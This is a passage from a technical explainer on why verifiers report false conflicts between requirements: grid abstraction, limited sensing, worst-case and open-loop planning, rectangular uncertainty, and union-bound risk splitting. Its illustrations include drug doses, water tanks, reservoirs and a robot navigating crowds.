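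Even if the shapes are exact, the model can still introduce error because it does not record where in a cell the system was. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (Janssens, Banse and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a controller applies the same input for two short steps. The first step leads from the starting cell to two cells. The second step has to start from every point in both cells, including points the system could not have reached, and it leads to 12 cells. Three of them touch an obstacle, so the method rejects the input. If the method instead calculates one step of twice the length, it finds that the system reaches only four cells, none of which touches the obstacle.

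This error grows with the number of steps, as Brorholt and colleagues found with a cart that is pushed left or right to balance a pole. On a 20-by-20 grid, the unsafe marks spread until no safe cell remained, though stopping the calculation after three rounds gave a roughly correct outline of the safe region. A 30-by-30 grid kept a safe region however long the calculation ran.

Longer steps reduce the error but give the controller fewer chances to change course, which can also make a problem infeasible. Janssens and colleagues therefore let the controller choose between short and long steps.

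*Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (2019) describes the opponent in these games as an accumulation of real disturbances, such as wind, and the uncertainty that the grid adds. The game does not distinguish between the two, so if the policy loses, the result does not show which one caused the loss.

### Cells with no apparent exit

Suppose a car moves forward 2 metres at every step, and a cell covers the road from 16 to 20 metres. A car at 16.5 metres is still in the cell after one step, so the model needs a step from the cell to itself, called a self-loop. Since the model does not record where in the cell the car is, the environment can choose the self-loop every time and keep the car there forever, although the real car leaves within two steps.

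Self-loops cause no problems when the only requirement is to avoid something, because a car that stays in a safe cell is safe. They matter when the system must also reach a destination. Suppose a robot must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. If the direct route hits the obstacle and the detour crosses a cell with a self-loop, the model has no policy guaranteed to do both. Janssens and colleagues note that short time steps make self-loops more common, because the system moves less in each step.

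Unlike the 72 extra steps, a self-loop can reflect real behaviour. The car at 16.5 metres does stay in its cell for one more step, although it cannot stay there forever. Some systems can stay in a cell forever. Peper and colleagues tested one that settles at a fixed point, and no valid proof can remove the self-loop on the cell containing that point. For other cells, they delete the self-loop once they have proved that every real state leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps. For systems with random disturbances, *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* identifies the steps that chance can produce from every state in a cell with at least some minimum probability. Such a step is bound to occur in the long run, so the opponent cannot hold the system back indefinitely.

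### Requirements that must hold throughout a cell

Grouping also changes the requirements. A requirement may hold at some points in a cell and fail at others. To stay sound, the verifier counts a cell as meeting the requirement only if every point in it does, which Peper and colleagues call "must" satisfaction.

In the main example, a vehicle has to come within 8 units of a goal in an area of 50 by 40 units. With ten cells along each side, each cell measures 5 by 4 units. The true goal region is a disc of about 201 square units, but only four cells, with a total area of 80, lie entirely inside it. The vehicle must therefore reach a target less than half the size of the real one. The grid also enlarges the obstacle, since a cell counts as blocked if any point in it is too close to it.

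When two requirements restrict the safe region from opposite sides, grouping states into cells can leave no cell that satisfies both. Suppose a robot in a corridor 8 metres wide must stay at least 1 metre from the left wall and at least 1 metre from the right wall. The model divides the corridor lengthwise into two cells, each 4 metres wide. The right-hand cell satisfies the first requirement everywhere and the left-hand cell satisfies the second, but each contains points that break the other requirement. The verifier finds no cell that meets both, although the robot could drive anywhere in a band 6 metres wide. Calculating the robot's motion more accurately would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the grouping. The modeller has to move the cell boundaries or add more cells.

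### When the sensors do the grouping

The modeller chose the groups described so far, but real sensors group states too. Suppose the tank has a gauge that shows only "dry", "allowed" or "overflow". The gauge reads the same at eight different levels, and the policy has to act on the reading.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, study games of this kind. A policy must choose the same action after any two histories that gave the same readings. What the policy can know is a set K, which contains every state the system could be in, given the readings and actions so far. After an action a and a new reading o, the set becomes

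K(new) = Post(K, a) ∩ o

Here Post(K, a) is the set of states that action a can lead to from a state in K, o is the set of states that give the new reading, and ∩ keeps only the states in both sets.

If the operator knows that the tank starts at level 4, then K, the set of possible levels, is {4}, and after a fill it is {5}. The policy can track the level by counting fills and drains, so it can stay safe despite the poor gauge. If the operator knows only that the level is between 2 and 8, the policy can drain first, which gives levels 1 to 7, then fill, which gives 2 to 8, and alternate forever while the gauge reads "allowed". But if the tank may start at any level from 1 to 8, filling could make it overflow and draining could empty it, so no policy that relies on this gauge is safe.

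The third case gives the same result as the model with a single allowed group, but here the conflict is real. If the tank has to be safe from all eight starting levels, no policy that has only this gauge can meet both requirements. If the tank will start just once, at an unmeasured level, the operator is in the same position as the rescuers at the mine. One exact reading would resolve the conflict, because the policy could count from that level.

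In the first two cases, a verifier that uses the single group would still wrongly report a conflict. At every step the abstract game resets K to the full range from 1 to 8, even when earlier readings and actions have ruled out some of those levels. A policy that considers only the current reading also ignores this history, so it must always fill or always drain, and both fail. As the 2007 paper points out, a policy that sees the exact state can meet a safety requirement without memory, but one with limited sensing may need memory. Keeping track of K takes a lot of computation because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. Even the tank's ten levels allow 1,023 sets.

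Choosing at random sometimes helps a policy with poor sensors. In one game in the paper, the opponent moves to one of two states that look alike, and the policy has to guess which. The opponent can defeat any fixed rule for guessing, but a policy that guesses at random has a one-half chance of success at each attempt, so it eventually reaches its target with probability 1. This works only when the policy can guess wrong and try again. For safety requirements, according to the paper, a policy can win with probability 1 exactly when it can win with certainty, so random choice cannot keep the tank with an unknown level safe.

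How much a "yes" means also depends on the sensors. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) notes that many abstraction methods produce controllers that need to know the exact state, which real sensors usually cannot supply. The paper's own method produces controllers that need only the current cell, and it allows for measurement errors that could place the system in a neighbouring cell. If the cells match what the sensors can distinguish, the model's conservatism partly reflects a real limit of the machine. If the sensors can distinguish states much more finely than the cells do, the same controller discards information that could have resolved the conflict.

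*Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* separates the two causes by testing for them in order. The procedure first refines the model until it finds a policy or a counterexample that the real system can produce. If it finds such a counterexample, it runs the full-information test described earlier. If that test finds a policy, the distinctions required in the new model show which sensors to add.

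The paper tests the first stage on a robot that must move to a second room and stay there without hitting the walls or two moving obstacles. The robot can read one of its two coordinates only at every other step, and a move along that coordinate covers from 1 to 1.5 units. No policy worked with the 11 conditions that the first model could distinguish, but the procedure found one with 45. Between readings, the robot keeps track of the lowest and highest values the coordinate could have and makes only moves that are safe for every value in that range. The poor sensor did not cause the conflict. In a second test, the robot also could not see the obstacle in the other room, but the procedure still found a policy.

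## How planning for the worst case creates apparent conflicts

A model can record every state exactly and still produce an apparent conflict, because designers rarely know all the numbers in it. They may not know how a patient will respond to a drug, how people in a crowd will walk, or which of several hypotheses about harm is true. Designers usually plan for the worst case by accepting only a policy that is safe in every model in the uncertainty set. Engineers call this robust control, and mathematicians call it robust optimization.

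### One policy for every candidate

Write U for the uncertainty set and m for a candidate model in it. Robust feasibility, as defined earlier, is the claim that

∃π ∀m ∈ U: m(π) ⊨ Φ

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Swapping the two gives the weaker claim of separate feasibility, in which the policy may differ from one candidate to the next:

∀m ∈ U ∃π: m(π) ⊨ Φ

Suppose a doctor must choose a dose d of a drug. Let θ be the patient's sensitivity, expressed as the smallest dose that works for that patient. Earlier trials put θ between 1 and 2 milligrams, and the drug becomes toxic more than 0.5 milligrams above θ. The two requirements are

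d ≥ θ
d ≤ θ + 0.5

A doctor who does not know θ needs a dose that meets both requirements for every θ from 1 to 2. The first requirement is hardest to meet at θ = 2, where the dose must be at least 2 milligrams. The second is hardest to meet at θ = 1, where the dose must be at most 1.5 milligrams. No dose meets both limits, yet every patient has a range of safe doses, such as 1.2 to 1.7 milligrams for a patient with θ = 1.2. The contradiction arises because the two requirements have different worst-case patients.

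Suppose a blood test shows that θ lies between a and b. The dose must be at least b and at most a + 0.5, so a safe dose exists exactly when b − a is 0.5 or less. Even a test that shows only whether θ is above or below 1.5 is enough, because the doctor can give 1.5 milligrams to patients below the cut-off and 2 to those above it.

That test works only if it makes no errors. If it may misclassify patients within 0.1 of the cut-off, a result of "below" allows any θ from 1 to 1.6, which is too wide. A test with cut-offs at 1.375 and 1.625 would tolerate errors of up to 0.125 at each, with doses of 1.5, 1.75 and 2 milligrams for the three groups.

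Without a test, the doctor, like the rescuers at the mine, has to treat the conflict as binding. If a test is available, "measure, then dose" is a single policy that works for every patient. A model with one fixed dose cannot represent this policy, so a verifier that uses the model will report a conflict even when a test is available.

### Decisions that can wait

The original form of robust optimization makes this simplification. Ben-Tal (2018) lists its assumptions in *Robust Optimization*. All decisions are "here and now", meaning their numerical values are set before the uncertain data become known. The decision maker is responsible for the consequences only if the data lie in a given set. The solution must satisfy the constraints for all data in that set, without even small violations.

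Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, drop the first assumption for decisions that can wait. An adjustable decision is a function of the data, so the solver looks for a rule instead of a number. A fixed number is a rule that ignores the data, so every solution of the static problem also solves the adjustable one.

The lecture notes *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* show how large the difference can be. The task is to find the smallest x₁ that satisfies

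x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1
x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂

where neither x₁ nor x₂ may be negative, and ζ is an unknown number between 0 and ρ. If both have to be fixed in advance, the first condition is hardest to meet at ζ = ρ and the second at ζ = 0. Together they require x₁ ≥ ρx₁ + 2, which gives x₁ ≥ 2/(1 − ρ). This is 20 when ρ is 0.9 and 200 when ρ is 0.99. When ρ is 1 the condition becomes x₁ ≥ x₁ + 2, which no number satisfies.

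If x₂ can be chosen after ζ is known, the rule x₂ = 1 + 2ζ makes x₁ = 4 enough for every ρ up to 1. Suppose another requirement limits x₁ to at most 10. The static calculation then shows a conflict when ρ exceeds 0.8, but the adjustable calculation has a solution for every ρ up to 1.

The same problem would arise at the water tower if its operators had to fix the whole day's pumping at midnight. The tank has room for 127 litres of variation, so the highest and lowest possible totals drawn by any hour could not differ by more than that. On a day when the town uses 6,000 litres, the operators would need a forecast accurate to about 1 per cent either way. They don't need such a forecast if they replace what consumers drew in the previous 15 minutes.

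Some variables that a static model fixes in advance are not decisions. Solvers often need extra quantities, called analysis variables in the lecture notes, to write a requirement in a form they can handle. Suppose two pipes leak into a 1-litre tray that someone empties daily, and together they never leak more than 1 litre a day. The tray never overflows. A solver might represent the leaks by upper bounds y₁ and y₂ and check that y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. If the bounds have to be fixed in advance, each must be 1, because either pipe could leak the whole litre. Their sum is 2, so the check fails. Letting the bounds depend on the actual leaks removes the false alarm, and this is legitimate because nobody has to act on the bounds.

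The adjustable problem is hard to compute because it requires a search over functions, and Ben-Tal and colleagues report that it is NP-hard in most cases. They therefore restrict adjustable decisions to affine rules of the form y = a + bζ, so the solver only has to choose a and b. In some important cases, this produces a linear program or another standard problem that computers can solve efficiently.

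Restricting the rule to be affine can itself create an apparent conflict. Suppose ζ lies between −1 and 1, and y must be at least |ζ| and at most |ζ| + 0.5. The rule y = |ζ|, which consists of two straight pieces, meets both requirements. An affine rule cannot meet both, because it must be at least 1 at both ends of the range and therefore at least 1 at ζ = 0, where y can be at most 0.5. Later researchers developed piecewise rules like y = |ζ|.

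The modeller must also specify what information each decision can use. This is simple for an inventory, because the manager placing today's order knows the demand on earlier days. The lecture notes contrast this with a construction project in which two facilities are built in parallel. Which one finishes first depends on chance and on the manager's decisions, so the policy affects what information is available and when. The notes suggest letting decisions about a job depend only on the jobs that must come before it. This leaves out some useful information to keep the calculation manageable, but it can still be far less conservative than fixing every decision at the start.

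### Plans that ignore future measurements

Control engineers ran into the same problem in model predictive control, where the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the new state and plans again. An "open-loop" worst-case planner looks for one sequence of inputs that works whatever disturbances occur. A "feedback" planner looks for a sequence of rules that each set the input based on the state at that step.

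Consider a system whose next state is

x(next) = x + u + w

The controller chooses u between −2 and 2, and the disturbance w can take any value from −1 to 1. The state x must stay between −2 and 2. The rule u = −x cancels the current state at every step, so the next state equals w, which is always within the safe range, and the system can stay safe forever.

An open-loop planner cannot find this policy. Disturbances accumulate over its plan, so after k steps the state could be anywhere in a band 2k wide. The permitted region is 4 wide, so a two-step plan just fits but no three-step plan does. A controller that looks three steps ahead therefore reports infeasibility before it has moved. Looking further ahead let the controller avoid a conflict in the earlier example of the moving object, but it creates one here because the planner does not account for measurements that the controller will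 certainly make.

*Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems* (Scokaert and Mayne, 1998) showed that the feasibility difficulties disappear when planning accounts for future feedback. *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2004) describes open-loop planning as generally too conservative, often severely underestimating what the system can do.

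Feedback planning requires more computation. For linear systems with convex costs, the planner needs to consider only the extreme values of the disturbance, but the number of extreme sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Ten steps with one disturbance give 1,024 sequences, and ten steps with three independent disturbances give more than a billion. The planner assigns a series of inputs to each sequence, subject to a "causality constraint" that prevents the inputs from depending on future disturbances. Without this constraint, finding a plan would show only that each disturbance sequence has some suitable response, which the controller might need foreknowledge to choose. Kerrigan and Maciejowski formulate the problem as a single linear program that can be solved in advance, so the controller can apply a precomputed rule while it runs.

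### An opponent that picks a new model at every step

Many planning problems are modeled as Markov decision processes, which give the probability of each next state from the current state and the chosen action. If designers know these probabilities only roughly, they specify a set of possible distributions instead. The set is rectangular if the distributions for each state, or for each state-action pair, can be chosen independently of the rest. A worst-case analysis can then use one candidate model in one state and a different candidate in the next.

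This assumption makes the calculation easy. Let V(s) be the highest probability of success that a policy can guarantee from state s. Then

V(s) = max over a, min over p in U(s, a), of Σ p(s′) V(s′)

Here U(s, a) is the set of distributions allowed after action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The computer solves one small problem for each state and repeats this until the values settle. This works because nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in any other. If the choices are linked, the computer can no longer treat the states separately, and finding a policy that works in every candidate becomes the NP-complete problem described earlier.

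However, the resulting model contains combinations that no single candidate allows. Suppose an electric boat must deliver a parcel across a lake and return on a battery that lasts 70 minutes. A crossing takes 40 minutes against the wind and 20 minutes with it. The wind blows from either the east or the west all day, but nobody knows which, so the round trip takes 60 minutes in either case. A rectangular model allows the wind direction to differ between crossings, so the boat can face a headwind both ways and need 80 minutes. The verifier therefore reports that delivering the parcel and returning in time are incompatible.

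A rectangular model also makes learning useless. If θ could change between the blood test and the dose, the test would not help the doctor. In the card game described earlier, drawing more cards helps the player only because the same deck stays in play. If an opponent could swap the decks between draws and again before the guess, the draws would reveal nothing about the deck in play, and no strategy could guarantee a better than 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly.

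The form of the rectangular set also affects the result. Suppose one of two doors is locked. If the set has a separate piece for each action, the worst case is that whichever door the policy tries is locked, so the guaranteed chance of getting through is zero. If the set has one piece for the whole state, the locked door is fixed before the policy chooses, so picking a door at random succeeds half the time.

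The world model in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a set of distributions for each state and action. If the verifier allows a new choice from that set at every step, the world model is rectangular, and the verifier treats any fixed but unknown fact about the world as something that can change from one step to the next.

Bordais and Raskin (2026) drop rectangularity because the environment in their model stays the same throughout. Andriushchenko and colleagues keep it in their game with the chair, but each time they split the rooms into smaller groups, the opponent has fewer rooms to switch between.

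Designers can also limit how much may go wrong at once. In an example from Ben-Tal, an investor divides one dollar among 200 assets. One is a bank deposit with a certain return of 5 per cent. The other 199 have higher average returns, but each may do worse than the deposit. If the model allows all of them to have their worst year together, the robust answer is to leave the whole dollar in the bank. Because the returns are independent, Ben-Tal can discard enough extreme combinations to leave a 0.5 per cent risk that the guarantee fails, which raises the guaranteed return to 12 per cent.

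A requirement to earn at least 10 per cent would be infeasible in the first model and feasible in the second. But the gain depends on the assets' returns being independent. In a market crash many assets fall together, and the investor could earn much less than 12 per cent.

### The freezing robot

Robots that move among people often face an apparent conflict of this type, which Trautman and Krause (2010) called the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops. The thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) adds that the robot may also make needless detours, although a feasible path typically exists. When one does, the requirements to reach the other side and to avoid touching anyone conflict only in the planner's model.

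One cause is that uncertainty in the forecast grows over time. Suppose a pedestrian is walking down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide, and the forecast allows a drift of up to 0.5 metres to each side per second. After t seconds the possible positions cover a strip t metres wide, and after 4 seconds they fill the corridor. A robot half a metre wide can no longer fit past the strip after 3 seconds. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot would have travelled 90 centimetres by then.

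This is the open-loop problem again, since the robot will see where the pedestrian goes long before they meet. Some researchers therefore kept the uncertainty in their forecasts small and constant, reasoning that the robot replans continually. Trautman argues that neither this nor perfect forecasting can solve the problem in general. If people approach shoulder to shoulder, their paths leave no gap, even when the planner forecasts them exactly. When the planner treats those paths as fixed, each additional person occupies more of the same floor, and the penalty it assigns to the robot's best path rises without limit as the crowd grows. Uncertainty makes this worse because more of the floor looks occupied.

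People cross such crowds every day because they make room for one another. Trautman's thesis contains tracks of a group walking side by side that opens up to let an oncoming pedestrian through. Planners that forecast each person separately leave out this response. Adding it as one more possibility would not help a worst-case planner, which would still plan for people not making room. The planner needs to assume that people will usually cooperate.

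Trautman's method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a probability distribution over the future paths of each person and of the robot. For every pair and every moment, it multiplies the probability of a combination of paths by the factor

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h is a safety distance and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two would collide, about 0.40 at distance h and about 0.99 at distance 3h. Combinations that include a collision therefore become very unlikely. The robot takes the first step of the most probable combination, then measures and calculates again.

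Trautman considered a simpler model in which everyone gives way to the robot, but rejected it because it would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous. Trautman instead modeled the robot as one more pedestrian. If a person does not make room, the measurements soon outweigh the assumption that people cooperate, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through a 20-square-metre area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the planners received the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The team attempted around 800 runs over about three months and collected 488. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making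 progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the team counted the run as unsafe.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate forecast for each person | Unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs |
| Cooperative model | Unsafe in 28 per cent of 89 runs |
| Cooperative model with likely destinations | Unsafe in 19 per cent of 108 runs |
| Cautious planner that only moves straight ahead | Always safe, but could not get through above 0.55 people per square metre |
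| Human operator by remote control | Always safe in 85 runs |

The planner with separate forecasts found few safe paths through the crowd, so its overcautious model led to more dangerous behaviour: it tended to send the robot along the walls, where the robot could not steer accurately enough to avoid hitting things. The straight-ahead planner was safe because it waited until the crowd thinned out.

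The cooperative planner was unsafe in all five of its runs above 0.8 people per square metre, where customers stood nearly shoulder to shoulder. The team acknowledge that the operator, who had to stay within a few metres of the robot, probably influenced the crowd. People also have to notice a robot to cooperate with it. Customers barely saw the first version once the crowd exceeded 0.3 people per square metre, so the team gave the robot a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

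*Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) reports that planners that model cooperation were common by 2017. One obstacle for these planners is the number of possible paths. If each person can move in eight directions at every step, five people have 8⁵⁰ possible joint paths over ten steps. Trautman and Patel's planner starts from the most likely paths and adjusts them to one another, which takes about 0.2 seconds on a laptop. On 242 runs with recorded pedestrians, it was competitive with humans in safety and efficiency. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, by Fan, Cheng and colleagues, also deals with robots that lose track of their own position because the crowd blocks their view, as can happen in train stations and airports.

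### When pessimism is justified

The recorded crowds also showed the danger of assuming too much cooperation. One planner had no collisions in simulation but was unsafe in 17 per cent of Trautman and Patel's runs with recorded pedestrians. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, had no collisions in an earlier study but was also unsafe in 17 per cent of their runs. Trautman and Patel blame simulated people who make room too easily. The recordings may have the opposite bias, since recorded people cannot step aside for a robot that was not there, but the simulations still made the planners look safer than they were.

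Some people don't cooperate at all. When someone blocked the cafeteria robot, it turned on the spot to look for a clear path. One customer noticed this and moved round with it to stay in front. This was harmless fun, but a thief or saboteur could exploit a predictable robot in the same way. A rectangular model may be accurate for an opponent who watches the policy and adapts at every step. Kerrigan and Maciejowski give another reason to plan for the worst case. Their disturbance can jump between any permitted values and has no known probabilities, so a designer has no basis for dismissing a bad case as unlikely.

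These arguments do not justify every form of pessimism. Allowing a policy to use future measurements does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the policy must still be safe in every candidate model. An open-loop plan is more cautious only in that it ignores information. By contrast, treating an unknown quantity as constant requires a physical reason, such as a wind that is known to hold its direction all day. Assuming that people will cooperate requires evidence from real crowds, and any guarantee based on that assumption fails when they do not.

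Shrinking the uncertainty set without new evidence is even riskier. A doctor who assumes, without testing, that θ lies between 1.3 and 1.8 can give everyone 1.8 milligrams and meet both requirements in the model. But a patient with θ = 1.1 would receive 0.2 milligrams more than the safe limit.

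## Why adding requirements makes apparent conflicts more likely

Each extra requirement rules out some policies, so a longer list is harder to meet in the real system as well as in the model. Conservatism makes this worse because the verifier also rejects some policies that do meet each requirement. Suppose a valve can take any setting from 0 to 10. One requirement holds for settings up to 6 and another for settings from 4 upwards, so any setting from 4 to 6 meets both. If a cautious verifier can prove the first only up to 4.8 and the second only from 5.2, it approves four-fifths of the settings that meet each requirement but cannot prove that any setting meets both.

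Some methods also lose more per requirement as the list grows, because of the way engineers divide a joint specification into parts.

### Where separate checks lose nothing

Checking requirements one at a time does no harm in itself. For a fixed policy π and a single uncertainty set U,

∀m ∈ U: m(π) ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ⟺ (∀m ∈ U: m(π) ⊨ φ₁) ∧ (∀m ∈ U: m(π) ⊨ φ₂)

where ⟺ means "exactly when". Logicians say that "for all" distributes over "and".

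The rule holds even when the requirements have different worst cases. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) gives the example of two constraints, x₁ + d₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ + d₂ ≤ 0, where the unknowns d₁ and d₂ are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. Although d₁ and d₂ can't both equal 1, x₁ must still be −1 or less because d₁ might be 1, and the same goes for x₂. A solver that lets each unknown range from 0 to 1 independently gets the same answer. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) states the general result that designers can replace a shared uncertainty set with a separate range for each constraint without changing the answer. Checking the requirements separately therefore does not cause the conflict over the fixed dose, since no fixed dose suits every patient.

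All the requirements must be checked against the same policy, because each requirement may be met by some policy even when no single policy meets them all. In the coarse model of the tank, one policy prevented overflow and another kept the tank from running dry, but none did both.

The rule also fails for requirements joined by "or". Suppose a plant has two backup pumps and at least one must work after any single fault. Each pump has some fault that disables it, so a verifier that looks for one pump that works after every fault finds none. Gorissen and colleagues call the constraint-by-constraint version of such requirements overly conservative and say they do not see how to model the requirements correctly.

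### Shared quantities with separate bounds

Suppose two machines share a power line with a capacity of 1.2 units. One draws θ and the other 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the total is always 1 unit and the line is never overloaded. If one engineer reports the first machine's maximum load and another reports the second's, both correctly answer 1. The sum is 2, so the line appears too weak, but the two maxima never occur together because the first requires θ = 1 and the second requires θ = 0.

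The leaking pipes described earlier had the same problem, and bounds that vary with the leaks solved it. Here, keeping θ in the formula until the two loads are added is enough, because θ + (1 − θ) = 1, so θ cancels before the worst case is calculated.

An example from Gorissen and colleagues shows how much a split can remove. In concrete terms, two repair vans wait at positions x₁ and x₂ on a road, and a breakdown can happen at any point ζ from −1 to 1 kilometre. Both vans drive to it, and together they may cover at most 2 kilometres:

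|x₁ − ζ| + |x₂ − ζ| ≤ 2

The vans can wait at equal distances on either side of the middle, up to 1 kilometre away. If they wait at −0.5 and 0.5, for example, a breakdown at 1 means trips of 1.5 and 0.5 kilometres, a total of 2. But if the solver gives each van its own fixed bound, both bounds are 1.5 kilometres, and their sum of 3 exceeds the 2-kilometre limit. With separate bounds, the only arrangement that passes has both vans in the middle. If the vans must also wait at least 500 metres apart, the solver reports a conflict, although positions −0.25 and 0.25 meet both requirements.

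The mistake is easy to make because the two versions are equivalent when ζ is known. Gorissen and colleagues advise against splitting one uncertain quantity across several constraints. Their exact version of this example has one constraint for each combination of signs, so two vans require four constraints.

Adding a slack variable can have a similar effect. The constraint (2 + ζ)x ≤ 1, with ζ between −1 and 1, allows x to be as large as 1/3. Modellers often rewrite such a constraint as an equality, (2 + ζ)x + s = 1, where s is the unused amount. If s must be chosen before ζ is known, the equality can hold for every ζ only when x = 0, so any requirement that x be positive seems to conflict with it.

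Telling the solver how the unknowns are linked does not always help. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that supplies two stores, each with a demand of up to 1 unit, at a total transport cost of 300 per unit. When each store's demand has its own separate range, the robust plan costs 600.

- If the second store always needs between 0.5 and 0.75 units more than the first, the first never needs more than 0.5, and the cost falls to 450.
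- If the two demands add up to at most 1.5, a fixed plan still costs 600, because either store might need a full unit.
- With the same limit on the total, the cost falls to 450 if the company can see the demand before it ships goods from its depots to the stores, because one depot can serve both.

If the company has only 500 to spend, the limit on total demand removes the apparent conflict only if the model allows the later decision.

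### Dividing a limit on failure

Many safety limits are probabilities. A joint chance constraint requires all the requirements to hold together with at least a given probability, such as 95 per cent. Engineers often divide the allowed failure probability among the requirements using Boole's inequality, or the union bound. Under this bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With ten requirements and a joint failure limit of 5 per cent, an equal division allows each requirement a 0.5 per cent probability of failure. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) calls this division a risk allocation. The shares can be unequal as long as their sum stays within the joint limit.

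This method is sound however the failures are related, but their relation determines how much stricter it is than necessary. If the ten failures are independent, each could have a probability of 0.512 per cent, so the method's limit of 0.5 per cent is only slightly too strict. If they always happen together, each could have the full 5 per cent, so the limit is ten times stricter than necessary.

Suppose five reservoirs on one river must each stay between a lower and an upper limit, which makes ten requirements. The weather shifts all five levels by the same normally distributed amount, and each permitted band is four standard deviations wide. Operators who aim for the middle of each band fail only when the shift exceeds two standard deviations in either direction, which has a probability of 4.6 per cent, so they meet the joint limit.

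Under the equal division, each level must stay 2.58 standard deviations from both limits. This requires a band 5.15 standard deviations wide, so the verifier reports a conflict. Unequal shares do not help, because each reservoir needs at least 4.6 per cent and the five together need about 23 per cent. If the levels varied independently, the chance that at least one left its band would be about 21 per cent, and the conflict would be real.

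*Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) describes splitting the total risk ε equally among the 2n volume limits of a chain of n reservoirs, so each limit gets ε/(2n). The resulting limits depend on how much each reservoir's inflow varies, but not on whether the inflows rise and fall together.

One of the methods tested in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats each requirement exactly and then combines them with the union bound. On packing, matching and routing problems with three to ten joint requirements, its solutions always met the joint limit but were on average 1.6 to 7.5 per cent worse than the best known, depending on the setting. A planner who also needed 99 per cent of the best attainable value could therefore see a conflict where none existed.

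Their own method does not divide the limit. It produces 1,000 candidate solutions with different degrees of caution and tests each on a million simulated cases, counting a case as a failure if any requirement breaks. The best candidates that passed were on average within 0.04 per cent of the best known value, but a few fell just short of the joint limit in a fresh test. A certified version raises the pass mark by

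√(ln(N/δ) / 2V)

where N is the number of candidates, V the number of simulated cases and δ the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With δ at 5 per cent, the increase is 0.22 percentage points. This version met the limit in every problem and lost at most 0.64 per cent on average.

The certificate also uses a union bound, this time over the candidates, but their number affects the bound only through a logarithm. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million would raise the pass mark by only 0.29 points. The guarantee assumes that the simulated cases come from the true distribution.

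*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) likewise describes the sum of individual risk bounds as easy to calculate but conservative, and derives a much tighter estimate.

A joint constraint can also be rewritten as an equivalent single constraint. If each requirement has the form gᵢ ≤ 0, all of them hold exactly when the largest gᵢ is at most 0, so *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) constrains only the maximum.

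Staying safe throughout a journey is also a joint requirement, with one part for each moment. A drone that drifts into a forbidden zone is probably still there a moment later, so its failures tend to coincide. Dividing the allowed risk among time steps can therefore leave much of it unused. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) directly calculate the probability that the whole journey is safe. Their model contains a "failed" state that the system can never leave, so the final state shows whether the whole journey was safe. A computer can then find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. For continuous systems, they use a grid and prove bounds on the error it introduces.

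An exact calculation lets the optimiser use the whole permitted failure rate, and Schmid and colleagues show that the resulting policy may include actions that are certain to fail because they reduce the average cost. In a small example, one action has zero cost and always fails, while another has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25 per cent, the policy with the lowest average cost picks each action half the time, so half its runs are certain to fail. When only the cost of successful runs counts, always choosing the second action is equally good and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. In a simulated delivery task with a 60 per cent target, the standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy. A policy that counted only the cost of successful runs reduced their average cost from 21.8 to 19.7.

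### Teams that guard against different ranges

In the dose example, the dose had to be at least θ and at most θ + 0.5 milligrams. Suppose one team must make sure the drug works and another must prevent poisoning. The first team estimates from its data that θ is between 1.3 and 2.0, so it requires at least 2.0 milligrams. The second estimates from its own data that θ is between 1.0 and 1.6, so it requires at most 1.5. Together, these are the same limits that a single team would set if it allowed for every θ from 1.0 to 2.0, because the lower limit depends on the highest θ that either team allows for and the upper limit depends on the lowest.

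If both ranges are right, θ lies between 1.3 and 1.6, and any dose from 1.6 to 1.8 milligrams meets both requirements. The rule about separate checks does not apply here, because the two teams' "for all" claims cover different sets of θ values.

Pooling the ranges is justified only if they describe the same quantity. If one team studied adults and the other studied children, a single dose for both groups has to cover the whole range from 1.0 to 2.0, and the conflict is real. The hospital could still give the groups different doses.

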